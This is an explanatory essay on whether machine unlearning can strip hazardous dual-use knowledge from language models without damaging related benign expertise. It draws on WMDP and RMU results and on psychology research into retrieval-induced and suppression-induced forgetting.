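# Can Hazardous Knowledge Be Removed Without Damaging Adjacent Benign Expertise?

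## What is to be removed, what is to be kept, and how the damage is measured

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security. Some of what a model learns from this material could help a person cause great harm. Several research groups have therefore tried to produce models that lack the dangerous knowledge and keep everything else. In their results, removing the dangerous knowledge tends to remove some related harmless knowledge too.

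A public-health student might ask how a respiratory virus spreads through a household, a question that belongs in any introductory course. A specialist knows how to alter a virus in the laboratory, which helps to develop vaccines but could also help somebody build a weapon. Knowledge like this, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm, is called dual-use. The student and the specialist rely on the same basic account of what a virus is and how it gets from one host to the next, so removing the specialist's knowledge from a model could also make the model worse at teaching the student.

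### Forgetting, keeping and the trade-off between them

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When the model processes a prompt, it uses the weights to compute activations, the intermediate numbers from which it produces its answer. Unlike a database, the model has no separate entry for a fact about influenza. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a specific piece of information in a model's weights. Two bodies of knowledge may depend on many of the same weights and activations, and their entanglement is the degree of this overlap.

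Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says the model should lose whatever knowledge a set of sample texts demonstrates, while its performance on tasks unrelated to those texts should not change. Elsewhere, the paper sets a stricter requirement, called locality, that all the model's benign abilities survive. Only the stricter requirement covers the student's question, which is benign but closely related to the specialist's knowledge. Nearly all the difficulty involves such adjacent knowledge, meaning benign knowledge close in subject to what the developer removes.

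A developer specifies what to remove and what to keep by giving the method two sets of examples. The forget set is text or questions representing the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set represents the knowledge to be kept. For the best-known biology experiments, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a forget set of research papers on hazardous topics and a retain set of papers on general biology. The retain set excluded any paper that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves some biology in neither set. A harmless paper on how a virus spreads may well use the excluded words, and a method trained on only these two sets gets no direct signal to protect what such a paper contains.

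Collateral loss is the drop in benign knowledge or ability that a removal causes. Researchers measure it either with exam questions or with the model's prediction error on text, which they call its loss (here always "model loss" or "prediction loss", to keep it apart from collateral loss). For a text of $N$ tokens, a token being a word or part of a word, the model loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

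where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69; at one tenth the loss is about 2.3. So a high loss on biology articles means that the model knows biology less well, and a successful removal raises the loss on the forget set while leaving the loss on the retain set alone.

A figure for forgetting means little by itself, because anyone can make a model forget virology by wrecking the whole model. What matters is the price. Suppose a method has various settings $s$, each producing some amount of forgetting $F(s)$ and some collateral loss $C(s)$. Its trade-off curve gives the least collateral loss the method achieves at each level of forgetting:

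$$C^{*}(f) = \min\{\,C(s) : F(s) \ge f\,\}.$$

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, tried several ways of keeping biology out, and plotted the loss on biology text against the loss on everything else as training went on. The better method has the higher biology loss at the same loss on everything else. They also plotted biology loss against loss on biology-adjacent knowledge. This second plot is more useful here because a method can appear to do little damage to knowledge of history and law but still do considerable damage to knowledge of fields close to biology.

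Average loss can also be misleading. A model that assigns almost no probability to a handful of biological terms can have a high average loss while still knowing the rest of the subject, so Shilov and colleagues also checked that loss had risen broadly across biology tokens. More generally, a published curve shows how much damage one method did. This is only an upper bound on the damage that removal requires, because a better method might do less.

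### A benchmark that stands in for dangerous knowledge

Most experiments in this field use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published. It has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

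The questions are a proxy because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself partly serve as a manual. The question-writers instead covered precursors of hazardous knowledge (research that comes before the dangerous step), neighbours (topics close to the sensitive ones) and components (single parts of a larger capability). This approach assumes that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the most hazardous knowledge.

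Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, such as school textbook material, and they want to keep as much of it as possible. The middle level is expert-level virology, and the highest is instructions for a biological weapon. The questions test the middle level, which unlearning is supposed to remove in order to eliminate the highest level as well.

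Part of the loss to science is therefore deliberate. The biology questions include 228 on dual-use virology and 228 on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that vector research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but they judged that wide public access to it would bring little value and might do harm. A gene-therapy laboratory could reasonably disagree, but when a model loses this material, the method has worked as intended. In chemistry, they wrote questions but did not unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the safety benefit outweighed the damage to the model's general abilities. They also left most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of the questions so that nobody would unlearn it by following the benchmark.

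Researchers have to judge where the middle level ends, and they have not agreed on an answer for virology. Li and colleagues treat the loss of introductory virology as a fault in their method, which they say "unlearns too much". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) leaves virology out of its test of benign biology because the subject overlaps so heavily with the WMDP questions, and uses high-school and college biology instead. A fall in virology scores therefore counts as damage only in the first paper. Bogen and colleagues doubt that a clean line exists. They point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that hardly anyone would want a model without high-school chemistry.

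Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and tested one model on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive questions of the same type. It is weaker evidence that either set tracks the ability to do harm. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, but they don't take a high score to show that it could combine that knowledge to do harm.

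The forget set matches the questions less well than one would expect. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. This analysis suggests that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget texts. To lower the score as far as possible, a method therefore has to remove knowledge that those texts don't contain, which is often adjacent knowledge.

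### Refusing, suppressing and never having learned

People use "removal" for three quite different outcomes, and each threatens the student in its own way.

A developer can train a model to refuse hazardous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a user may still get at it with the right wording, known as a jailbreak. A student with a benign question is affected only if the model mistakes it for a dangerous one, and rephrasing it may then be enough to get an answer.

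Suppression goes deeper, making stored knowledge hard to reach without erasing it. Early accounts described unlearning as erasure. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language summary by the organisation that led the project, contrasts refusal with unlearning, which it describes as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Later evidence casts doubt on this. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a test of models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, a method that trains a model to predict the forget set badly. If the knowledge had gone, the forget texts should have produced activations like those for texts the model had never seen. Instead, the activations for never-seen texts stayed close to those for retained texts, while those for the forget texts lay far from both, so the model still distinguished the texts it was supposed to fail on. The danger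 for the student is that a question about how a virus spreads resembles the forget set closely enough to set off the same failure.

The third possibility is data filtering, in which the developer leaves the material out of training so that the model never learns it. The damage this does depends on what else was in the discarded documents. One way to distinguish filtering from suppression is by how quickly the model picks up the knowledge when it is later trained on the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned biology with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method that Li and colleagues introduced. It needed 13 million tokens of biology text to get back to an ordinary biology loss, while models that had trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. The unlearned model had evidently kept something that the new training could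 build on.

Bogen and colleagues stress that a model that never read a text may still work out some of its contents from related material. It may also use the information when a user pastes it into the prompt. Knowing that a model never learned a text therefore doesn't guarantee that it can't reproduce or use what the text says.

### What the exam scores miss

The standard test of benign knowledge is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and include virology and college biology. Random guessing scores 25%. Researchers commonly pool all the subjects into one score, as *ICCU* (2026) does to detect collateral damage from its unlearning method.

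Averaging scores across subjects hides the damage that matters most here. If a model's virology score fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, its average over 57 equally weighted subjects would fall by about half a point. Similarly, RMU reduced one model's virology score to guessing level but lowered its overall score by only one point.

Many of MMLU's virology questions contain errors, which limits the obvious remedy of scoring virology separately. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts review 100 questions from each subject. They found errors in 57% of the virology sample, compared with an estimated 6.5% across the whole test. The official answer was wrong for about a third of the virology sample. Leading models of the time scored around 60% on the full sample and around 90% on the questions without errors. A knowledgeable model therefore scores at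 most about 60%, which is 35 points above guessing (25%) instead of the expected 75. A fall of 25 points on this test would erase most of that 35-point margin.

The WMDP score has the opposite problem, since a model can do well on it without knowing much. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Three language models given the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues kept the other 868 questions as a more robust test. Their own unfiltered model scored 43% on it, compared with 53% on the full biology part.

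A test-taker who is ignorant of the subject but has some feel for exams should score comfortably above 25% on WMDP, although researchers usually treat that score as the mark of complete ignorance. If a model scores 25%, the unlearning method may have removed facts and also disrupted the model's handling of biological text in general, including its ability to compare four answers and pick the most likely one. If so, the lowest WMDP score is a poor target, and pursuing it could add to the collateral loss.

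The result also depends on how answers are scored. A multiple-choice test can be scored by the letter the model gives the highest probability, or by comparing the probabilities of the answers' full texts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a case in which further training restored an unlearned model's original performance by the first measure but not by the second. Free-form answers would be closer to what the student or an attacker wants from a model, but according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), researchers have mostly used multiple choice to test whether capabilities were removed.

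None of these exams explains why weakening one piece of knowledge should hurt another. Psychologists have studied a version of that problem in people for decades. *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019), a review of memory research in psychology and computer science, traces one line of this work to a 1994 paper by Anderson, Bjork and Bjork on how recalling some items from a set makes the rest harder to recall. Work on language models has begun to borrow from this tradition. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) starts from the premise that a densely connected memory is harder to remove cleanly than an isolated one, and tests whether the same holds for a model. Researchers have also long debated whether the affected memories in the human experiments are damaged or merely inaccessible, a debate often missing from the model experiments.

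## How recalling or suppressing one memory impairs related memories in people

Recalling something usually makes it easier to recall again, but it can make related memories harder to recall, even though thinking of one thing tends to bring its associates to mind. By the 1970s, psychologists had found that the more members of a category people had already named during a memory test, the worse they did on the rest. This difficulty could have ended with the test. *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) showed that recalling some items still made related ones harder to remember a good while later, and named the effect retrieval-induced forgetting.

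### Practising half a category

In the first experiment, 36 psychology students studied 48 word pairs, each made up of a category and one of its members, such as "fruit–orange". There were eight categories with six members each. The students studied each pair for five seconds, in an order that mixed the categories.

The students then practised recalling half of the words in four of the eight categories, so a student might practise "orange" but not "banana". Each page of a booklet showed a category and the first two letters of a word, such as "fruit–or", and the student had ten seconds to remember the word. Every practised word came up three times, at widening intervals.

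After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, the students took a surprise test. They saw each category name and had 30 seconds to write down every member they remembered from any part of the experiment.

The main comparison is between two groups of words that each student never practised. Twelve of them, such as "banana", came from the same categories as the practised words. The other 24 came from the four unpractised categories and served as a baseline. The students had studied both groups for the same time, and Anderson and colleagues rotated the words so that each one took every role equally often. If students recalled the 12 related words less well than the baseline words, practising other words from the same categories must have been the reason.

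| Percentage recalled | Practised words | Unpractised relatives | Baseline words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 73.6 | 37.5 | 48.4 |
| Categories of familiar members (such as orange) | 81.0 | 40.3 | 56.0 |
| Categories of less familiar members (such as hickory) | 66.2 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

Practice raised recall of the practised words by 25.2 percentage points but lowered recall of the unpractised words in the same categories by 10.9 points, from 48.4% to 37.5%. That drop is more than a fifth of what the students would otherwise have remembered. Each practised category contained three practised and three unpractised words, so recall of the category as a whole still rose, from 48.4% to about 56%, and the loss is not visible in that total.

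Goodmon and Anderson (2011), in *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval*, found the same pattern with higher overall recall. Their participants remembered 81% of practised words, 68% of words from unpractised categories and 55% of unpractised relatives. Recall of the relatives was therefore 13 points below the 68% baseline, again a drop of about a fifth.

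In the 1994 experiment, recall fell by 15.7 points for the familiar words and 6.3 points for the less familiar ones, the reverse of what Anderson and colleagues had predicted. The difference remained when they expressed each loss as a proportion of its baseline.

Students tended to write down the practised words first, which alone might have interfered with recall of their relatives, even if the earlier practice had no lasting effect. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues therefore controlled the order by asking 48 students for one word at a time, giving the category and the first two letters. Even before students had recalled any practised words from a category, they recalled only 77.8% of familiar relatives, against 85.4% of baseline words in the same position, so the practice itself had done some harm. Recall of familiar relatives fell to 71.5% when they came after the practised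 words, 13.9 points below baseline words that came first in their category.

Recall of the less familiar relatives did not fall in this second experiment (62.9% against 62.7%), and the average loss across both kinds of word was too small to rule out chance. A third experiment, with 64 students, mixed familiar and obscure words in the same category to separate the effect of the practised words' familiarity from that of their relatives' familiarity. Recall of familiar relatives fell by about 9.5 points whether the student had practised familiar or obscure words. Recall of less familiar relatives was about 6 points above baseline, although that gain may have been chance. The risk to a word thus depended on how familiar that word was in its category. Practising either "orange" or "guava" could impair recall of "banana", which comes to mind as soon as one thinks of fruit, but practising other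 fruits was unlikely to impair recall of "guava".

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Twenty years later there were enough experiments to average. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, combined 512 samples from 143 papers. Because the papers used different tests, they expressed each result as a standardised difference,

$$g = \frac{\text{baseline recall} - \text{recall of relatives}}{\text{standard deviation of recall}},$$

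with a small correction for sample size. By convention a value of 0.2 to 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.38.

In studies that had people practise retrieving some words and reported results in percentage points, recall of related words fell by 8.7 points on average. The drop was 10.9 points when participants could recall the words in any order and 5.0 points when researchers controlled the order. Roughly half of the usual laboratory effect therefore seems to arise during the final test, when people recall the practised words first and this interferes with recalling the related ones. The 5.0-point figure is the better estimate of the forgetting caused by the practice itself. Murayama and colleagues point out that it may be somewhat low, because the average includes experiments designed to prevent or reverse the effect.

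Researchers have also found the effect with pictures, videos, personal memories, arithmetic facts and conversations. In one experiment that Murayama and colleagues describe, participants read about two burglaries, and each householder's name served as the category for the objects in that house, so the categories existed only within the experiment. Across 175 samples with such newly learned groupings, the average effect was 0.33, nearly the same as the overall average.

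The difference between familiar and less familiar words also held up, though on less evidence. In the twelve samples that compared the two directly, the averages were 0.51 for familiar words and 0.18 for less familiar ones. In the four that controlled the order of recall, they were 0.49 and zero.

When participants reread some of the pairs instead of trying to recall them, their memory for the rest of the category showed no clear loss. The average effect over 17 samples was 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Rereading can improve memory for the chosen words about as much as recalling them does, so that improvement alone doesn't explain why recall harms related memories. This result has been prominent in the dispute over whether the related memory is weakened or only blocked.

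How long the forgetting lasts is less clear. The 1994 experiments showed it after 20 minutes. For tests a day or more after practice, Murayama and colleagues initially found an average effect of only 0.09, which might well be zero. But nearly half of those samples had used text passages, in several cases because the researchers were looking for benefits to unpractised material. The remaining 21 samples averaged 0.40, slightly above the 0.35 for same-day tests. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found forgetting that lasted as long as a week, but it disappeared if participants occasionally saw the unpractised items again during the practice.

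Other results suggest quicker recovery. *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) reviews experiments that compared a test after a few minutes with one after 24 hours. Many found clear forgetting at the short delay and none at the long one. Bäuml and Kliegl warn that such comparisons can mislead, because all memories fade over a day. For example, if recall of baseline words falls from 60% to 30% and recall of related words falls from 50% to 25%, the gap shrinks from ten points to five even though the related words haven't recovered. Both groups have simply lost half. This could explain a smaller gap after a day, but not one that has closed completely. The published results support an effect that reliably lasts tens of minutes and sometimes days, and that can be undone by seeing the lost material again.

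### Keeping a memory out of mind on purpose

Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories by Executive Control*, introduced the think/no-think task, in which people deliberately try to forget, unlike the students in the earlier experiments. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, describe the usual procedure. Participants learn pairs of words such as "tomato–vest" until they can recall the second word when shown the first, the cue. They then see about two-thirds of the cues again, several times each, and are told to recall the second word for some and to stop it from coming to mind for others. The remaining pairs provide the baseline. Finally, participants try to recall the second word of every pair.

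When people recall fewer suppressed words than baseline words, psychologists call the difference suppression-induced forgetting. This score measures the intended effect on the suppressed memory, so any harm to other memories needs a separate test.

Stramaccia and colleagues combined 25 studies that compared healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait. In the healthy participants, suppression had an effect of 0.28, on a scale like the one above, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.43. Stramaccia and colleagues caution that this may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Participants who were more depressed showed almost no effect (0.05). For those who were more anxious, the estimate was negative (−0.21), meaning that suppression, if anything, made the unwanted words easier to recall. Healthy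 people forgot more when the instructions told them how to suppress a memory, either by stopping themselves from remembering it or by thinking of something else, than when they had to find their own method.

A larger analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), combined 500 effects from 120 studies. Suppression reduced later recall by about 6 percentage points when the test used the original cue and by 5 or 6 when it used a new one. On recognition tests, in which people only have to say whether they saw a word before, the reduction was 2 to 4 points. It was larger for personal memories than for words or pictures. The results varied widely between studies, and Clark and colleagues could explain only some of the variation.

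Several attempts to reproduce the forgetting caused by suppression have failed. In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues ran three experiments modelled on the original, with word pairs such as "ordeal–roach", and did not find the effect. More recently, a collaboration reported in *Suppression-induced forgetting* registered its plan in advance and tested 150 healthy adults online with an experimenter present. The effect was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.20. The collaborators calculated that the data were nearly eight times as likely if suppression does nothing as if it causes forgetting. They acknowledge that running the task online may have made a difference.

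Wolsink et al. (2026) describe the effect as usually small and occasionally absent. They suggest that scoring each word as remembered or forgotten may be too crude to detect it, and that how long people take to recall a word could be a more sensitive measure.

An average over published studies can show an effect because studies that found none went unpublished. A preregistered study is much less open to that problem, so the null result from the 150 adults deserves more weight than its sample size alone would give it. Still, it is one study against an average from 120. Suppression-induced forgetting may well be real, but it is small and depends on conditions that researchers have not fully identified. The evidence for retrieval-induced forgetting is much stronger.

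The think/no-think score doesn't show whether suppression harms memories other than its target. In *Inducing Amnesia Through Systemic Suppression*, Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016) tested whether it harms unrelated memories formed close in time to the suppression. Between the trials of a think/no-think task, participants saw pictures of objects in places where they didn't belong. Later they saw the places again and tried to remember the objects. They remembered objects shown amid suppression less well than those shown while they were recalling words normally.

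Hulbert and colleagues called this an amnesic shadow. The forgetting increased with the amount of suppression around a picture. Brain scans linked it to reduced activity in the hippocampus, which people need in order to store new memories of events. On this account, people stop an unwanted memory by reducing activity in a system that also records whatever else is happening, so they can forget an unrelated picture because of when it appeared. The finding concerns pictures that nobody tried to suppress, so the failed replications of suppression-induced forgetting don't directly count against it. It does mean that a test confined to related memories could miss part of the damage.

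### When related memories survive or benefit

In their 1994 study, Anderson and colleagues scattered the members of each category through the study booklet and left out pairs with an obvious link, such as "cat" and "mouse" among the animals. They did this because a link between two members could give a student another way to recall the unpractised one and so offset the impairment. "Orange" and "banana" were both fruits, but the experiment gave students little else to connect them. Knowledge outside the laboratory usually has more connections.

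Anderson and McCulloch (1999), in *Integration as a general boundary condition on retrieval-induced forgetting*, found in three experiments that recalling some members of a category impaired memory for the others less when participants had been told to link the members as they studied. Participants who made such links without being told to had the same protection.

These links were made during the experiment. Goodmon and Anderson tested whether associations people already have also protect against forgetting, by varying how many ran between the practised words and related, unpractised ones. In all four experiments, unpractised words with few associations to the practised words showed clear forgetting, while those with many showed none. Participants benefited even without using the associations deliberately. This is strong evidence against the simple idea that the more closely two memories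 are related, the more recalling one will harm the other.

But the connections apparently protect an unpractised memory only if they link it to a practised one. Anderson, Green and McCulloch (2000), in *Similarity and Inhibition in Long-Term Memory*, had participants look for similarities among the words they had studied. Bäuml and Kliegl report that practice caused no forgetting when participants found similarities between words they would practise and words they would not. Forgetting remained when they found similarities only among the unpractised words. When practised and unpractised words were very similar, practice even helped the unpractised ones.

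Attending to differences can also protect memories. Bäuml and Kliegl describe an experiment by Smith and Hunt in which participants listed differences between members of a category, which reduced or eliminated the forgetting. This can be reconciled with the results on similarity, which it seems to contradict. A word is most vulnerable when it shares a cue with the practised word and the person has little else in mind that connects or distinguishes them. Thinking more about either their similarities or their differences makes the word compete less with the practised one.

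Similarity also reduced a different kind of forgetting in older experiments. People learned one response to a cue and then a second response to the same cue, which usually made the first harder to recall. *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* reviews this work and reports that the harm dropped from substantial to almost nothing when the two responses were related in meaning.

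Text is closer to what people learn from a course or a textbook, because its sentences explain one another. In *Retrieval-Induced Facilitation*, Chan, McDermott and Roediger (2006) had people read an article and answer questions about part of it. A day later, the participants did better on related questions they had not been asked before, so the practice had helped related material instead of harming it.

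Chan (2009) then varied the coherence of the text. Some participants read passages with the sentences in their proper order, and others read the same sentences shuffled. They answered some questions and later took a test that included new ones. Answering the first questions made people who had read shuffled passages worse at the new ones. It did not impair people who had read coherent passages, and it improved their performance on the new questions when the test came after a long delay. Both groups had read the same facts, so only the coherence of the text could explain the difference.

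Murayama and colleagues pooled the studies that manipulated coherence in this way and controlled the order of recall. The average forgetting effect was 0.25 over the seven samples with poorly integrated text and 0.01 over the seven with well integrated text. Integration therefore removed the harm on average, and quite consistently, but these figures show no general benefit. The benefit seems to require a delay as well as a coherent text.

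The delay between study and practice also matters. In the standard experiment, people begin to practise within about five minutes of studying. Bäuml and Kliegl review a decade of studies in which people began between ten minutes and two days after studying, and the effect reversed, so that recalling some of the material made the rest easier to remember. These studies mostly used lists of unrelated words, so they don't directly show what would have happened to the fruits. But the same reversal appeared with prose passages of about 300 and about 1,800 words, both after half an hour and after two days. Bäuml and Kliegl's explanation is that people's frame of mind has changed by then, and recalling part of the material brings back the one in which they learned it.

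The impairment also seems to depend on how long people initially studied the material. Across word-pair experiments that controlled the order of recall, Murayama and colleagues found that the effect shrank by about 0.03 for every additional second participants had spent on each pair. At that rate, studying each pair for ten seconds instead of five would reduce the effect by 0.15, when the average in experiments of this kind is only about 0.22. Because the comparison is between experiments that also differed in other ways, study time may not be the whole cause. But the finding fits the rest of the evidence that related memories are most vulnerable when people have learned them briefly, as separate items on a list.

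## Whether the related memory is weakened or only blocked

When someone practises recalling "orange" and later fails to recall "banana", the memory of "banana" may have weakened, or it may be as strong as before but blocked by something else. The recall score is the same in either case, so psychologists have had to find indirect ways to tell the two apart.

### Three explanations

According to the inhibition account, the harm happens during practice. The prompt "fruit–or" brings several fruits to mind, and "banana" competes with "orange". To settle on "orange", the person weakens the memory of "banana" itself, which is still weak at the test. *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Levy, 2012) presents this as an active process whose purpose is to make competing memories less accessible. Nobody in this debate argues that practice erases the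 memory.

According to the interference account, the harm happens during the test. Practice strengthens the link between "fruit" and "orange" and leaves "banana" alone. Later, "fruit" brings up "orange" so readily that "banana" doesn't get through. In a simple version of this idea, the chance that a cue brings up a word is the word's share of the total strength of everything linked to that cue:

$$P(\text{banana}\mid\text{fruit}) = \frac{s_{\text{banana}}}{\sum_i s_i},$$

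where $s_i$ is the strength of the link between "fruit" and the $i$-th fruit. Suppose there are six fruits, each with a strength of 1, so that "banana" has a chance of 1/6. If practice raises three of the others to a strength of 3, the total becomes 12 and the chance for "banana" halves to 1/12, although its own link hasn't changed.

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod, in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context* (2013), proposed a third explanation, the context account. People remember things better when they can bring back the circumstances in which they learned them, including what they were thinking and doing. Moving from studying words to searching for them changes this mental context. At the test, "fruit" reminds people of the practice session, which is more recent but didn't include "banana". A category they didn't practise, such as "sport", came up only in the study session, so it reminds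 them of that session instead. This helps them recall the baseline words but not "banana", though on this account the memory of "banana" is again intact.

Few researchers deny that interference plays some part, but Murayama and colleagues point out that they disagree about whether inhibition does too. In 2003 Anderson listed four kinds of result that he thought interference alone could not explain, and most later experiments have tested one of these. The meta-analysis by Murayama and colleagues gives an average for each, in the standardised units used above. These averages are best compared with 0.22, the typical effect in the 280 samples that controlled the order of recall and so limited the forgetting that arises during the test.

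### Asking with a new cue

If practice weakens "banana" itself, people should have trouble recalling it from any cue, even one not used in the experiment, such as "monkey". If "orange" only blocks "banana", they should not have this trouble with "monkey", because practice didn't link "monkey" with "orange".

Anderson and Spellman introduced this test in 1995 in *On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition*. Their participants studied some words as red things ("red–blood", "red–tomato") and others as foods ("food–radish", "food–cracker"), and then practised recalling "blood" from "red". Radishes are also red, so "radish" could compete with "blood" during this practice even though participants had studied it only as a food. The test cue for "radish" was "food", which they had not practised and which is unrelated to blood. Practice still impaired recall of "radish", and it also impaired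 recall of "tomato" from both "red" and "food". Anderson and Spellman concluded that interference was not a sufficient explanation and that inhibition must be involved.

Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of 0.16 across 67 samples with new cues, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.24. This is smaller than the usual effect but unlikely to be zero. It may be smaller because a new cue removes any effect of interference and leaves only the inhibition. Another possible reason is that inhibition also weakens the link between "fruit" and "banana", which doesn't matter when the cue is "monkey".

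Several teams have failed to reproduce the result, and critics suspect that the new cues are not truly new. Someone who sees "monkey" may silently think of "fruit", and "orange" can then block the answer. Storm and Levy describe an experiment by Camp, Pecher and Schmidt in which only participants who noticed the connection between the test and the study list showed forgetting, as this objection predicts. Defenders of inhibition reply that a person who thinks of both "fruit" and "monkey" has two cues, which should make recall easier. Weller and colleagues tested this reply by telling participants to think of the original category during the test, and the forgetting disappeared. Silent use of the old cue therefore seems more likely to hide the forgetting than to cause it, though this leaves Camp and colleagues' result without a good explanation.

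Recognition tests avoid such cues by showing the word itself. Participants see "banana" and say whether they studied it, so "orange" is unlikely to block it. The average effect over 58 such samples was 0.32, if anything larger than the yardstick. However, Verde and Perfect found forgetting when people took their time over each word and none when they had to answer quickly. People with more time may search for details of the study session, and interference could affect that search.

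Veling and van Knippenberg used a task in which participants didn't have to remember anything. They saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. They were slower to accept unpractised relatives such as "banana" than baseline words. The average effect for indirect tests like this was 0.12 in samples that controlled the order, and Bäuml and Kliegl note that some of these tests show no effect. The results are hard to explain by interference alone, but the effects are small.

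### Recalling or only rereading

Anything that strengthens "fruit–orange" should cause interference, including rereading the pair. Inhibition should occur only when people search their memory and rivals come to mind. Ciranni and Shimamura found in 1999 that only recalling the chosen items made related ones harder to remember, although rereading strengthened the chosen items about as much. The near-zero average effect of rereading is consistent with this and is one of the strongest pieces of evidence for inhibition.

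Raaijmakers and Jakab, who defend the interference account, suggested as an explanation that rereading may strengthen the memory of "orange" without doing much for its link to "fruit", and that only a stronger link would block "banana". A fairer comparison would exercise the link without making people search for a fruit, by showing them "orange" and asking them to recall "fruit". No other fruit competes with "orange" in this exercise, so the inhibition account predicts no forgetting, while the interference account predicts the usual amount.

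Anderson, Bjork and Bjork tried the reversed task in 2000 and found no forgetting. But when Murayama and colleagues combined seven samples, the average effect was 0.37, as large as the ordinary effect, with a wide confidence interval (0.04 to 0.71). The studies disagreed sharply, as two teams, both critics of inhibition, found forgetting and three others did not.

Task difficulty seems to matter. Raaijmakers and Jakab used less typical members of a category, such as "ball" for "round", and gave participants no letters of the category name as hints. This harder version reduced later recall of the other members. Rupprecht and Bäuml (2016) replicated this result with recall. On a recognition test, however, only ordinary recall practice caused forgetting. To explain both findings, they proposed that inhibition weakens competitors during practice, which any test can detect, while blocking arises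 during the final test and matters mainly when the cue is vague.

### Stronger and weaker competitors

According to the inhibition account, people inhibit a fruit only if it comes to mind during practice, so strong competitors should be forgotten more than weak ones. Most versions of the interference account predict that weak memories suffer at least as much. The difference between familiar and obscure words, in both the 1994 experiments and the later averages, favours inhibition. But the average effect of zero for obscure words, from the four samples that controlled the order of recall, has a confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.39, so the true effect could be substantial.

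Other experiments varied competition without changing the category. Shivde and Anderson used words with one common and one rarer meaning. Practising the rarer meaning made people forget the common one, but practising the common meaning did not make them forget the rarer one. In another experiment that Storm and Levy review, participants studied a list and were then told either to remember it or to forget it. They then recalled new members of some of the same categories. This practice impaired recall of the words they had been told to remember but not of the words they had been told to forget, presumably because the latter no longer came to mind.

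Some results conflict with the prediction that items that compete more are forgotten more. In *The role of item strength in retrieval-induced forgetting* (2009), Jakab and Raaijmakers varied each word's position among the members of its category on the study list. People tend to remember early items better, so these should have competed more, but they showed no more forgetting than later ones. Williams and Zacks found as much forgetting for obscure words as for familiar ones. Storm and Levy object that participants in both studies chose the order in which they recalled the words, so interference during the test could have masked a difference.

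The result for newly learned groupings, such as the burgled houses, is harder to dismiss. Their members had no prior connection to the cue, so they should have competed weakly. Even with the order controlled, their average effect was 0.21, almost the same as the yardstick. Murayama and colleagues suggest that people trying to recall such material search their memory of the recent study session, where all of it competes strongly.

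That suggestion is reasonable, but it shows how hard the prediction is to test. Researchers often can't say beforehand whether a change will raise or lower competition. Longer study, for example, might make "banana" more intrusive, or tie it to "orange" and so protect it. Anderson and Levy have since added that a very strong competitor may be too strong to inhibit, so forgetting would rise with competition and then fall. A theory this flexible can fit nearly any single result. Raaijmakers and Jakab argue against it in *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), and Jonker and colleagues cite them as arguing that the inhibition account is poorly specified.

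### How much the practised words gained

If "banana" is forgotten because "orange" has become a stronger competing memory, then strengthening "orange" more should cause more forgetting. If inhibition causes the forgetting, how much "orange" is strengthened should not affect how much "banana" is forgotten.

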